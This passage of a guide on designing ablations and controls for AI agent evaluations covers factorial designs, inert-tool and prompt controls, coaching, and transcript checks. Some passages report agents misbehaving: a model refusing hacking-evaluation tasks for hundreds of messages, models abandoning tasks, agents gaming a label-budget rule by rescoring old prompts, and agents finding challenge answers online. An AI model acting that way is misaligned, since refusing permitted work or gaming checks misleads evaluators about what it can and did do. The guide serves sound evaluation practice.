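The full scaffold gained 7.3 points, which is 1.5 points less than the sum of the four components' separate changes (8.8). That gap amounts to one or two tasks. Lin and colleagues conclude that the components interfere with one another, but they compare the full scaffold's gain with the sum of only the three gains (11.1), which omits the 2.3 points lost with the system prompt.

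They also note that memory alone beat the full scaffold on the hard tasks, which they attribute to several components repeating the same checks. A simpler explanation is that the other three components may just hurt performance on hard tasks. In the table, the changes from each of the four components alone sum to −0.1 points on those tasks, close to the full scaffold's +1.6. The evidence for overlap is stronger on the 55 medium tasks, where the separate changes sum to 18.1 points but the full scaffold gained 10.0.

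The result for the system prompt is weak too. A loss of 2.3 points is about two tasks, which could easily be chance. Lin and colleagues say that following the rules in the prompt depends on the other three components. If so, the prompt might help the full scaffold even though it hurts the plain one. Testing this would require an arm with the other three components and the original prompt, which the ablation lacks, so it gives little reason to delete the prompt from the full scaffold.

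### Shapley values

A Shapley value is one way to give each component a single number when its effect depends on the others. It is the average change in score from adding that component, taken over every possible order of adding the components one at a time. With two redundant parts, A adds 10 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 5. With the complementary parts, A adds 0 if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its value is 7.5. For two components, the Shapley value is always halfway between the add-one and leave-one-out effects.

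The values always sum to the difference in score between the plain and full scaffolds, so they divide the credit without counting any of it twice. Calculating them exactly requires a score for every combination. Five components can be added in 120 orders, but these orders involve only 32 different combinations, each run as one arm.

*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applied the method to an agent's planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules. On algebra problems, it compared each module's Shapley values across models with another model's grades of that module's work. The correlations were 0.81 for planning, 0.77 for reasoning and 0.67 for action, so the values seem to reflect real differences in the models' abilities.

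The average can mislead an evaluator who is choosing a scaffold. If two redundant parts each have a value of 5, she can't tell from those values that she can remove either one, but not both, without hurting performance. The average also gives weight to scaffolds that nobody would use, such as an agent with reflection but no tools.

### Liu's 32 combinations

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) is the most complete factorial test of a scaffold. It tested every combination of five components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The main tests used Llama-3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The benchmarks included HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A seed sets the random choices in a run, so ten seeds means ten repetitions.

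| Components | HotpotQA, 8B, ten seeds | GSM8K, 8B, one seed | HotpotQA, 70B, one seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.233 | 0.22 | 0.369 |
| Tools, reflection | 0.193 | 0.33 | 0.441 |
| Tools, reasoning, reflection | 0.220 | 0.43 | 0.441 |
| All five | 0.177 | 0.24 | 0.372 |

Adding reflection to tools hurt the 8B model on HotpotQA, helped the same model on GSM8K, and helped the 70B model on HotpotQA, so no single ranking of components fits all three columns. Comparing only a simple scaffold with the full one is also risky. On GSM8K, two of the four components other than tools nearly double the score, but this comparison would miss their effect because tools alone score 0.22 and all five components score 0.24. Planning was the main problem, because removing it from the full set raised the score from 0.24 to 0.42. A leave-one-out test would have shown this with one extra arm.

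Liu claims that in every setting, some smaller set of components matched or beat the full set. This is weaker than it sounds, since the best of many noisy scores will usually beat any particular one. For example, tools alone scored 0.284 on HotpotQA in the first run but averaged 0.233 over ten. The difference between tools alone and all five components is significant over ten seeds (*p* = 0.023), but the difference between the best set and all five at 70B isn't (*p* = 0.13).

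The study provides little evidence about current agents, because its models are small and old, each run had at most four steps, and each component was a short block of prompt text. "Memory" was an instruction to keep track of facts, which is unlikely to matter in a four-step run but might matter a lot over 400 steps. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the strongest model Liu tried, tools alone scored 0.396 and all five components together scored 0.398. When Liu paraphrased the prompts, tools alone still beat the full set in all three versions, but the ranking of the other combinations changed a good deal.

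### A good additive fit and many sign reversals

Liu reports two seemingly contradictory results for the 8B model on HotpotQA. An additive model with one fixed effect per component explains 91.6% of the variance in the 32 scores, so Liu says practitioners can assess components independently. But Liu also finds many cases where a component hurts one combination and helps a larger one, and warns against ranking components by a single number.

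The additive model's fit comes mostly from the difference between arms with and without tools. The 16 arms with tools average 0.204 and the 16 without them average 0.043. Calculated from Liu's published scores, that split alone accounts for about 86% of the variance. An evaluator would be choosing among the 16 arms with tools, where an additive model explains only about 37% of the variance. Part of the gap between the two groups doesn't reflect ability, because the tools component included the instructions for submitting an answer.

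The evidence for the sign reversals is also weaker than it looks. In Liu's main example, structured reasoning lowers the score by 0.068 when added to tools, but raises it by 0.094 when added to tools, planning and reflection. These figures come from one seed. Over ten seeds, the loss shrinks to 0.018, and the score with these four components falls from 0.254 to 0.170. Liu picked out the 20 largest reversals and similar irregularities from 325 comparisons built from the same 32 scores, and none of the 20 is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

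The HotpotQA data show one large effect and many differences too small to resolve with 100 questions. They don't justify treating components as independent or concluding that reversals are common. The GSM8K scores are better evidence that combinations matter, though they come from one seed.

On GSM8K, adding reflection to tools raises the score from 0.22 to 0.33, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 0.43, the highest in the table. These scores contradict Liu's further claim that someone who started with tools and added one component at a time would stop immediately because adding any single component lowers the score.

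### A rule for a small budget

Jarmak thinks that changing one factor at a time is usually enough to find the first claim that the evidence doesn't support, and recommends factorial designs when the budget allows. The budget usually allows one for two or three components. Running every combination takes four arms for two components and eight for three. With three, the eight arms are the plain scaffold, the full scaffold, the three add-one arms and the three leave-one-out arms. An evaluator can reduce the number of components by treating parts that make no sense separately, such as a debugger and its instructions, as one.

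With four or more components, an evaluator should start by running the plain scaffold, the full scaffold, and the full scaffold with each component removed in turn. She then drops any component whose removal clearly raised the score. In a single further run, she removes all the components whose individual removal didn't lower the score. If the score holds, she can leave them all out. If it falls, they were making up for one another's absence, and she adds them back one at a time.

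Suppose she has five components, 100 tasks and money for 1,000 runs, and the first seven arms score as follows:

| Arm | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Plain scaffold | 40 |
| Full scaffold | 55 |
| Without summariser | 70 |
| Without file editor | 38 |
| Without debugger | 37 |
| Without search | 55 |
| Without strategy advice | 54 |

She drops the summariser, and the remaining scaffold solves 70. Search and advice each look useless, so she removes both from that scaffold, and the score falls to 52. Putting back only search raises it to 69, and putting back only advice raises it to 58. She has used ten arms and 1,000 runs, while a full factorial would have needed 3,200 runs. She keeps the editor, the debugger and search, and reruns that scaffold on the tasks she set aside, because the best score among ten arms is probably partly luck. Differences in real evaluations are often smaller than these,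 and detecting them takes more runs per arm.

Starting from the full scaffold and removing one component at a time suits a safety evaluation because it keeps complementary components together. It works badly if two components do the same damage, because removing either one then changes nothing. If the full scaffold does no better than the plain one and no single removal helps, the evaluator should start again from the plain scaffold and add components one at a time.

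## Controls for added tools, prompts and coaching

An agent given a debugger also reads a description of the tool on every turn, may spend turns trying it out, and often gets an instruction to use it. A page of strategy advice lengthens the prompt and can change the format of the answers. A reminder to continue gives the agent extra turns. Any of these side effects could change the score, and none of the designs in the last section can separate them from the effect of the addition itself, because each design treats the addition and its side effects as one component. The evaluator needs another arm that keeps the side effects but leaves out the part she thinks changes the score.

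### New abilities and new interfaces

Some tools give an agent information or actions it didn't have, such as access to a live website. Others only make it easier to do what the agent could already do. Many do both. For example, a search tool that indexes code by meaning can find things that a text search misses, and it also lets the agent ask in plain English instead of composing a search command. To separate the effect of new abilities from that of convenience, the evaluator keeps the new interface but limits it to what the agent could already do.

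Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, a study from Microsoft, Purdue and Chicago, compared six sets of tools with nearly the same abilities:

- a command line alone, which served as the baseline
- the command line plus simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files
- the command line plus a search tool that accepts plain English, behind which a second copy of the model ran ordinary text searches without an index
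- blocks of Python code in place of all other tools
- the command line plus a scratchpad
- the command line plus a tool for recording hypotheses

The last two tools only store text. Three models each made ten attempts at 65 bug-fixing tasks with each set, for a total of 11,700 runs.

For each model, success rates were similar across all six sets. The tools mostly changed how the agents worked. With Python, agents took 41.6% fewer steps and used 56.3% fewer tokens. With the English search tool, they explored over 11% more files, though their final fixes were not much more varied. An evaluator who had added an indexed search tool and seen the same wider exploration would probably have credited the index.

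Xu and colleagues also conclude that the simple file tools make all three models more consistent. For the weakest, Qwen3Coder-30B, the chance that all nine of nine attempts succeed rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. The gains were much smaller for Kimi K2.5 (1.4 points) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.1 points). The two text-storing tools can serve as a control for these gains, since they should have had almost no effect. The hypothesis recorder raised Sonnet's figure by 1.8 points and the scratchpad lowered Kimi's by 1.7, so the file tools affected the stronger models hardly more than the text-storing tools did. Xu and colleagues found the gains for Qwen and Kimi stable with three times as many attempts, but they didn't repeat the test for Sonnet.

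In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) removed tools instead of adding them. One arm had the agent's normal tools, one had a command line without file-editing tools, and one had a single tool that executes code. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 93 computation tasks and 100 software repairs, three times each. The agent could run code in all three arms, so it could still do nearly everything in each. Pass rates with code execution alone differed by less than three percentage points from those of the cheaper of the other two arms, and none of the differences was significant. Code execution alone was 24.6% cheaper for Claude on computation and 19.9% cheaper for Codex on repairs. The other two cost differences (6.7% cheaper for Codex on computation, 14.4% more expensive for Claude on repairs) could be due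 to chance.

Codex has no switch that turns off its file-patching tool, so Yang and colleagues told the agent in the prompt not to use it. The restricted arms therefore had an extra instruction as well as fewer tools, a weakness that many ablations share. In the repair runs they checked, Codex called the forbidden tool 7 times in one restricted arm and 4 times in the other, compared with 344 times with its normal tools. It evidently followed the instruction, but these counts don't show whether the instruction changed anything else. An evaluator should disable tools in software where possible, and can otherwise give the baseline an instruction of similar length.

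Adding a tool together with an instruction to use it can confound their effects. In *How Should Agents See Code?* (2026), the arms with special tools for viewing code also included an instruction to use them, and the baseline had neither. An arm with the tools but no instruction would separate the two effects and show whether the agent uses the tools unprompted.

The evaluator should also compare interfaces only within a single scaffold. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compares ordinary command-line access with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting outside tools to an agent. In the command-line runs, with no MCP tools attached, Codex used 5.6 times as many tokens as a small scaffold called pi, and Claude Code used 28 times as many as pi. These figures come from two to four runs each, but differences that large would hide most effects of an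 interface.

### Tools that do nothing

According to *FlowPlan* (2026), the descriptions of MCP tools are at the start of Claude Code's prompt on every call and use tokens even if the agent never calls the tools. A description can also lead a model to make calls it doesn't need. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) measures this by giving the model the same question without a tool, with an unnecessary tool available, and with that tool available after the model has already used it in the conversation. The first two conditions differ only in whether the tool is available, and the last two only in whether the model has used it before.

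An inert-tool arm separates the effect of a tool's function from the effect of its presence. The tool keeps its name and description, but every call returns a message that it is unavailable. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks without a debugger, 45 with an inert debugger and 52 with a working one. Without the inert arm, the evaluator would see a gain of 2 tasks and probably discard the debugger. The inert arm shows that the debugger's presence reduces the total by 5 while its function adds 7. She can then shorten the description, or offer the debugger only on tasks that might need it.

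This arm can exaggerate how much a tool's presence hurts performance, because an agent may waste turns retrying a broken tool. She should count those retries. Alternatively, she could use a tool that accepts any input and returns a bland confirmation, as the scratchpad did.

The wording of an inert tool's description matters too. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) gave models an impossible data-submission task and a second tool that couldn't help with it. In one arm, the second tool was described as providing relief by clearing buffers and "restoring equilibrium". In the other, it only reported the system's status. Comparing the arms isolates the effect of the wording. To isolate a tool's function, an evaluator has to give the inert tool the real tool's description, word for word.

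### Mehta's browser tool

A tool can work properly, get plenty of use and still not help, because it addresses failures that rarely happen. Mehta (2026), in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, had coding agents build the same web application 90 times from one specification. A human evaluator checked 14 features and gave each 3 points if it worked at the first try, 2 if it worked after one corrective prompt and 1 if the agent never fixed it, so the maximum was 42. Some runs had Playwright, a tool that lets the agent operate the application in a browser. Six runs per configuration with Claude Opus 4.7 gave these results:

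| Reasoning effort | Browser tool | Mean score | Perfect at first try | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | No | 41.0 | 2 of 6 | $3.06 |
| High | Yes | 41.5 | 3 of 6 | $4.34 |
| Extra high | No | 42.0 | 6 of 6 | $3.33 |
| Extra high | Yes | 42.0 | 6 of 6 | $5.59 |

The tool raised the median cost by 42% at high effort and 68% at extra-high effort, mostly because the model kept rereading a conversation lengthened by screenshots and tool output. Without the tool, more reasoning raised the cost by 9% and improved results more than the tool did. When Mehta also counted the runs with a design prompt, the share of perfect first tries rose from 5 of 18 at high effort to 16 of 18 at extra-high effort.

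Every Claude Code run that had the browser tool used it, so lack of use doesn't explain the result. A better explanation is that a browser can't reveal the most common failure, which was in packaging the application to run in a container. Packaging failed at first in 40 of the 90 runs. But the tool didn't visibly help with interface faults either. With the older Opus 4.6, these faults appeared in 3 of 7 runs with the tool and 1 of 7 without it.

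The evidence on reasoning effort is much stronger than the evidence that the tool is useless. At extra-high effort the tool had no room to improve the score, and at high effort the difference between 3 of 6 and 2 of 6 is almost no evidence either way. The study also used only one application and one human grader, and Mehta didn't assign the conditions at random. The cost increase is clear, though. An evaluator would do well to read the baseline's failures before choosing a tool, and to include an arm that spends the tool's extra cost on reasoning, which is a form of budget matching.

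### Length, wording and position of a prompt

The basic control for a block of advice is a text of equal length that contains no advice and sits in the same place. Suppose the plain agent solves 40 tasks, the agent with advice 43 and the agent with the control text 36. The content of the advice adds 7 tasks and the extra length loses 4, so an agent with a shorter version of the advice might solve more than 43.

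No control text is perfectly neutral. Irrelevant text may distract the model, while general good-practice text may help it. If the evaluator can run both controls, the difference between their results shows how much the choice of text matters.

İşcan (2026), in *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, used such controls on a prompt based on the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that science advances through scientists trying to refute their own theories. The prompt tells a coding model to treat its program as a conjecture and devise severe tests for it. One control kept the headings, with words such as "severity", but removed the procedure beneath them. Another was the same length but gave only general programming advice. A very small model (half a billion parameters) made eight attempts at each of 164 short programming problems, and İşcan scored the answers by running tests on the code instead of having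 another model grade them.

| Prompt | Solved in at least one of eight attempts | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | |
| Full Popperian prompt | 56.7% | 22.0 |
| Headings only | 56.7% | 22.0 |
| General advice of equal length | 54.3% | 19.5 |

Someone who ran only the first two arms would have attributed the 22-point gain to Popper's method. İşcan concludes that the gain came from the structure that any such prompt imposes, since adding the procedure to the headings produced no measurable improvement. İşcan also warns that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary. The headings kept the Popperian words, and the full prompt differed from them in procedure and length. Testing vocabulary would require a prompt that gives the same procedure in ordinary words.

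Two further doubts remain. The 95% interval for the full prompt's advantage over general advice runs from −4.3 to +9.2 points, so the Popperian content could still be worth something. And the "structure" may be very mundane. The headings-only prompt included instructions on the format of the output, and the grader could score only code that it managed to extract. On a single attempt, the model solved 5.5% of problems with no prompt and 37.2% with the full one. Some of that jump may come from answers that the grader could read, and an arm with only the format instructions would test this. (İşcan's second test, on a much stronger model, started at 95.1% and left little room for any prompt to help.)

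The evaluator also has to check that the prompt reaches the model. One way of running İşcan's small model silently cut off input after 2,048 tokens, while the full prompt was about 4,874 tokens long. İşcan noticed this and ran the model another way. Otherwise, the arm with the full prompt would effectively have run without it.

The placement of advice matters most in long runs. After a hundred turns, a summariser may delete advice given in the first message, but text in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of every call) normally stays. Moving advice between the first message and the system prompt is a separate change and needs its own experimental arm.

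Paraphrases test whether an effect depends on a particular wording. Mehta condensed the advice on appearance in a long, insistent design prompt from Google's Antigravity agent into one paragraph. With Opus 4.7 at high effort, the application's appearance scored 3.0 out of 5 without a design prompt, 4.8 with the long version and 5.0 with the short one. The long version's length and insistent tone were evidently unnecessary.

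The long and short prompts gave less similar results on function. At extra-high effort, 4 of 6 runs with the long prompt were perfect on the first try, compared with 1 of 6 with the short prompt and 6 of 6 with neither prompt. Six runs are too few to tell whether the wording caused the difference, and Mehta ran the short version several weeks later.

A single paraphrase can't show how much results vary with wording. Suppose an agent solves 42 tasks at baseline, and 41, 43, 45, 46 and 52 with five wordings of the same advice. The average gain is 3.4 tasks, but an evaluator who had written only the last version would report a gain of 10. She should write all the versions before seeing results and report the average and the range. If she wants the highest score to compare with a safety threshold, she can pick the best wording, provided she reruns it on tasks she set aside.

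### Five kinds of coaching

Coaching needs a control for information as well as length. It can give the agent information about the solution, including some that an evaluator has but a real user wouldn't.

| Kind | Example | What it reveals about the solution | Could a real user supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General encouragement | "Keep trying and check your work" | Nothing | Yes |
| Strategy advice | "List several explanations and test each one" | A general method | Yes, if they know the field |
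| Task-specific hint | "The flaw is in the image parser" | Part of the answer | Only if they already know that part |
| Automatic reminder | A message after the third identical command | Nothing, unless the trigger depends on the hidden grader | Yes, with a short program |
| Human help | "The page still crashes when I log in" | Anything from a symptom to the whole answer | Yes, if the helper sees only what a user would see |

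Strategy advice may amount to hints if someone wrote it after reading failed runs on the test tasks. Scores with hints are useful because they show whether an agent can finish an attack once someone has found the flaw, but they belong in a separate column from scores without hints.

Human help is the hardest kind to standardise. Mehta's corrective prompts described the error without saying how to fix it, which is a good rule, but even these prompts tell the agent about a fault it might not have found alone. The evaluator should log every message and report both the score before the first message and the final score. The final score is realistic for an attacker who can watch an exploit fail, describe the symptoms to the agent and try again, but not for one who gets a single chance.

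### Encouragement that contains a fact

An experiment from June 2026 shows how easily encouragement can give an agent information about its task. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a prompt that would make a smaller model write poems that a hidden judge would score highly. The agent could have sample poems scored, and each score used up one "label" from a fixed budget. The experimenters tried two texts. The strategy text advised the agent to keep looking for different hypotheses, inspect good and bad examples, and run controlled comparisons. The learnability text said that near-perfect scores were possible and that a score of around 4 was far from the best.

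With GPT-5.5 as the agent and a budget of 1,000 labels, the learnability text raised the normalised score from 0.133 to 0.412. A long prompt that urged the agent to really try, without referring to the task, brought no improvement. So the gain probably came from the claim that a high score was achievable, not from the encouragement around it.

The experimenters knew that claim was true, and evaluators usually do too, because they choose tasks with known solutions. An attacker looking for a flaw in a new program doesn't know whether one exists, but can still tell the agent that it does, so the text is fair in a test of the highest achievable performance. To estimate how much the text would help an attacker in practice, the evaluator should also use it on tasks with no solution and measure how much effort the agent spends and how many false reports it makes.

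The experiment also split each agent's performance into how much of its budget it used and how much it gained per label. These can move in opposite directions. An agent that uses 400 labels and gains 0.001 per label ends up 0.4 higher, and so does one that uses 800 and gains 0.0005. With both texts and a budget of 10,000 labels, agents used fewer labels than before and scored higher, so they gained more per label. But they also used about 1.3 times as many of their own tokens, and part of the gain came from this extra thinking, which a count of labels alone would miss.

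Forcing agents to use more of the budget often failed. One scaffold intercepted every submission and told the agent to work harder. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent eventually claimed that it had run out of useful ideas and then stopped using labels, with an average of more than half the budget left. Another scaffold withheld the final evaluation until the agent had used 95% of its labels, and agents used them up by rescoring old prompts in large batches. Higher label use is therefore not evidence that coaching has made the agent do more useful work. Handing the work to a fresh copy of the agent with a written summary worked much better and, combined with the two texts, roughly doubled the baseline score.

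### Reminders and their triggers

An automatic reminder consists of a message and a trigger, the rule that decides when the scaffold sends it. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the scaffold looks for repeated calls to the same tool with the same arguments, and it words the reminder differently if the calls keep failing in the same way. Either the interruption or the advice could help, so the evaluator needs to vary them separately. Here is an invented example:

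| Arm | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 40 |
| Advice when the agent repeats itself | 48 |
| The word "Continue" when the agent repeats itself | 47 |
| The same advice equally often, at arbitrary turns | 41 |

Interrupting at the right moment accounts for 7 of the 8 extra tasks, and the advice for at most 1.

When a reminder is sent only to agents that get stuck, comparing runs that received it with runs that didn't is misleading, because stuck agents were already likely to fail. Suppose the reminder is sent in 30 of 100 runs and 9 of those succeed, while 45 of the other 70 succeed. The reminder looks harmful, because the success rate is 30% with it and 64% without it. The fix is to run the same trigger in the baseline arm, logging when it would first have fired but sending no reminder. If it would have fired in 30 baseline runs and 3 of those succeed, the reminder has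 raised successes among stuck agents from 3 to 9.

When coaching includes several reminders, like the three in ExploitBench, each needs its own switch. *DeltaSelect* (2026) reports tests of changes to a coding agent's workflow rules. Restricting the review of plans cut the cost from $2.64 to $2.01, but the score fell from 43.72% to 30.38%. The score of an unchanged configuration moved by about 4 points when it was rerun, so the fall is probably real. A later rule kept restarting the code-writing agent until it reported that it had finished. On one task, the number of checks passed rose from 0 to 46 of 48, but the overall score didn't improve. Changing both rules at once would have mixed their effects.

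### A control for each addition

| Addition | Control | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Tool with new information and a new interface | The same interface with only the old abilities behind it | The information helped, when the interface did |
| Any tool | The same description, with calls that do nothing | The tool is useless, when its function helps and its presence hurts |
| Tool with an instruction to use it | The tool without the instruction | The tool helped, when the instruction did |
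| Expensive tool | The same money spent on more reasoning | The tool is the best use of the budget |
| Strategy prompt | Text of equal length and position, without the advice | The advice helped, when any text would have |
| Structured prompt | Headings and format instructions alone | The procedure helped, when the answers only became easier to grade |
| Any prompt | Several paraphrases written in advance | The advice works, when one wording was lucky |
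| Encouragement | The same text without the claim that the task is solvable | The agent lacked persistence, when it lacked a fact |
| Task-specific hint | A separate score without hints | The agent can find the solution alone |
| Automatic reminder | A neutral message at the same trigger, and the same message at other times | The advice helped, when the interruption did |
| Human help | A log of every message and the score before the first one | The agent finished the task unaided |

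## Checking transcripts before comparing scores

A control arm can rule out a false explanation only if its runs went as planned. An inert debugger, for example, is a poor control if it crashes half the runs. Before comparing scores, the evaluator therefore reads the transcripts, or has a program or another model search them, and asks five questions in order:

1. Did the run finish?
2. Did the component load?
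3. Did the agent use it?
4. Did the agent's behaviour change in the way she intended?
5. Did the agent succeed by the intended route?

The order of the questions matters because a "no" to one usually makes the later ones pointless. For example, if a run crashed on its third turn, nobody can tell whether the agent would have used the debugger.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) say the log should contain everything the agent received, every step it took, its submission, and the grader's input, rubric and decision. Many evaluators save only the conversation, which is not enough to answer the second or fifth question.

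### Runs that failed for the wrong reason

AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from its own hacking tests, in which nine models each attempted 71 tasks ten times. The models, labelled A1 to A4 and B1 to B5 after their two unnamed developers, came out between February 2024 and May 2025. Whenever a model replied without calling a tool, the scaffold sent it a message to continue.

The worst fault affected B4. About 30% of its transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of B4's messages in those were refusals, typically submitted through the answer tool. B4 called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. These runs were scored as failures, although B4 had never tried the tasks. In an ablation, the same fault could make good advice look bad if a word in it triggered refusals.

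Other models gave up in less obvious ways. On ten tasks that no model solved, 20–60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 declared the task impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do. Fewer than 75% of these models' messages included a tool call, whereas the rate for a fully engaged agent would be near 100%. B1 also repeated itself, B2 and B3 became wordy and incoherent, and A4 kept switching between approaches. AISI could not say how many more tasks the models would have solved without these faults.

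Faults outside the model can look just like a lack of ability. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the paper behind HAL, carried out 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. They found that when an agent hit a provider's rate limit and failed silently, the benchmark recorded a wrong answer. They also had GPT-5 search 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks for particular problems. For 1,634 of these, from three benchmarks, they compared failed runs with successful ones:

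| Benchmark | Obstacle in the environment: failed runs | Successful runs | Tool error: failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 56.4% | 2.3% | 32.1% | 24.5% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 43.8% | 28.0% | 97.7% | 100% |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing published results) | 40.3% | 10.6% | 89.7% | 83.9% |

Tool errors were nearly as common in successful runs as in failed ones, so a tool error is a poor reason to discard a run. Obstacles such as a crashed browser or a missing software package are more worrying. But on AssistantBench, the contrast between successful and failed runs is partly a result of how obstacles were defined, because the search flagged one only when the run had ended without a final answer. Kapoor and colleagues also can't tell whether removing an obstacle would have led to success or just exposed another problem.

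A model that searches transcripts also makes mistakes. Human reviewers confirmed 87% to 100% of the flags they checked, but they tested only three of the search criteria and didn't measure how many cases the search missed. Missed cases can bias an ablation if they are more common in one arm, for instance because the added tool makes that arm's transcripts longer.

### Components that never reached the model

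Changing a setting in a configuration file may not change what the model does. AISI set reasoning to "high" for every reasoning model and allowed 4,096 reasoning tokens per message, but the reasoning models from developer A used hardly any of them. An evaluator comparing high and low reasoning on those models might have compared two nearly identical conditions and concluded that reasoning doesn't help.

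*Trace-to-Architecture* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) describes a similar fault with stored advice. In its method, a development agent (Claude Opus 5) repeatedly revises the scaffold of a weaker task agent. The scaffold includes a library of "skill cards", short texts that it inserts into the prompt when they seem relevant. In one example, the right card existed but a setting kept it out of the prompt, so rewriting the card would not have helped. The method therefore accepts a revision only if the logs show that the revised part was active.

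The evaluator can usually check this by searching for the tool's description or the advice in the text that the scaffold sent to the model. She should check a late turn as well as the first, in case a summariser has deleted the description or advice. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide by researchers at AISI and its US counterpart, also recommends looking for unavailable tools and unclear instructions. If the component loaded in none of the runs, the arm is a second baseline. She has to repair the fault and run the arm again, but she can still use the old runs to estimate how much the score varies by chance.

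### Offering a tool and using it

An agent can have a working tool and ignore it, as Jarmak's did for 41 turns. If the agent never calls the debugger in 100 runs, any difference from the baseline comes from the tool's description in the prompt or from chance. A null result then means only that offering the debugger with that description doesn't help this agent. The debugger might still help an agent that used it, which she can test by adding an arm that tells the agent to use it.

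When the agent uses the tool in some runs, it is tempting to look only at those. But the agent chose when to use it, and the runs in which it did so differ from the others in ways that affect success. Suppose a debugger works only on programs that compile. The baseline solves 43 of 100 tasks. With the debugger on offer, the agent solves 46:

| Runs with the debugger on offer | Runs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
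| Agent used it | 60 | 42 (70%) |
| Agent didn't use it | 40 | 4 (10%) |

The 70% is 27 points above the baseline's 43%, but most of that difference is a selection effect, because the agent reached the debugger only on tasks where it had already got the program to compile. Logging the trigger in the baseline, which solves this problem for automatic reminders, doesn't work here because nobody knows in which baseline runs the agent would have chosen the debugger.

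The safe comparison is between all the runs in each arm, which gives a gain of 3 points from the offer. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. If the offer has no effect on runs in which the agent ignores the tool, she can also estimate the effect of use:

effect of use = effect of the offer / share of runs with use = 3 / 0.6 = 5 points

This is the average gain on the kind of task where the agent chooses to use the debugger. The standard error grows by the same factor. The assumption can also fail, because a tool's description alone may change the score. Adding an arm with an inert tool would show whether it does.

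Using advice means following it. Wang and colleagues' development agent examined 13 failed runs on simulated household tasks and found that in nine of them the task agent had received the right guidance but not followed it. In one, the task agent cooled a cup when the task called for a mug. Better wording might have helped, but the development agent turned the advice into a software check that rejected the wrong object.

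### Testing whether the component did its job

Wang and colleagues also tested whether three components of a finished scaffold each prevented the error it was meant to prevent. The task agent ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and attempted 241 simulated science experiments. Some experiments require the agent to "focus" on an object, and focusing on the wrong one can end the task with a score of −100. Before the ablation, the researchers defined one target error for each component. They then removed the components one at a time and counted the tasks on which the matching error occurred.

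| Component removed | Target error | Tasks with the error, full scaffold | Tasks with the error, component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill cards | Wrong fact or answer | 4 | 28 |
| Action checks | A focus action that the checks would have blocked | 0 | 30 |
| Memory of the current task | Three or more repeats of an observation with a known result | 14 | 48 |

Removing any one of the three also lowered the average score by 14 to 20 points. That drop could have many causes, such as a bug introduced by the removal or a temporary problem at the provider. The error counts are stronger evidence because each one tests a specific prediction made in advance, and there is no particular reason to expect a general fault to bring back the predicted error.

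The three results aren't equally informative. The count of 0 for action checks is true by definition, since the checks block exactly those actions. It is more useful to know that 16 tasks became fatal without the checks, and that in 12 of them the run reached −100 at the action the checks would have blocked. Memory has a weaker link to fatal failures, because some of the tasks that became fatal without it didn't contain the target error. The published counts also omit errors that don't match the removed component. If removing the skill cards had also increased repeated observations, a general decline would be a better explanation.

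Each ablated arm ran only once, and the full scaffold's results came from a separate batch. Chance is unlikely to explain a jump from 4 tasks to 28, but a change in the provider's model between batches could have contributed.

An appendix to *Trace-to-Architecture* gives a formula that connects the error count to the score. Let *p* be the share of runs with the target error. Then:

change in score = (change in *p*) × (average score with the error − average score without it) + everything else

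The formula uses the averages from before the change. Suppose an agent submits untested code in 30 of 100 runs and succeeds in 3 of them. It succeeds in 42 of the other 70, so its score is 45. If a reminder to test cuts untested submissions to 10, the formula predicts a gain of −0.20 × (0.10 − 0.60) = 0.10, or 10 tasks, which would bring the score to 55. If the score rises only to 49, either the reminder did some harm elsewhere or the agent was mostly skipping tests on tasks it couldn't solve anyway.

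A component can fix the error it targets and still lower the score. On the same science tasks, replacing a minimal prompt with ReAct for the small model Qwen3.5-9B cut the share of runs with format errors from 13% to 3%, but fatal failures rose from 29% to 62%. In most of the additional failures, the agent made progress sooner than before and then took a fatal action.

The same kind of check works for additions. For the household tasks, the development agent tested its action checks and a new set of skill cards in all four combinations, on 32 tasks with two runs each. The checks alone raised completed tasks from 21 to 31 in both runs. Adding the cards gave 31 in one run and 30 in the other, so the development agent kept the checks and withdrew the cards. One check blocked 186 attempts to go to an object that wasn't in view, and after 168 of them the task agent switched to moving around or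 searching, as intended.

The evidence for the checks is good, although the development agent judged its own work on tasks it had used for development. The evidence against the cards is weak because 31 of 32 tasks were already complete, which left almost no room for the cards to help.

### Success by the wrong route

Successful runs need checking too, especially when the addition gives the agent a new way to cheat. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which hacking agents found the answers to challenges in online blogs. A browser may give one arm access to answers that the other arm can't reach, which can raise its score without making the agent any better at hacking. Finding an answer doesn't prove that the agent cheated, however. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases on AssistantBench in which an agent came across the correct answer online, and in at least two of them the agent carried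 on without using it.

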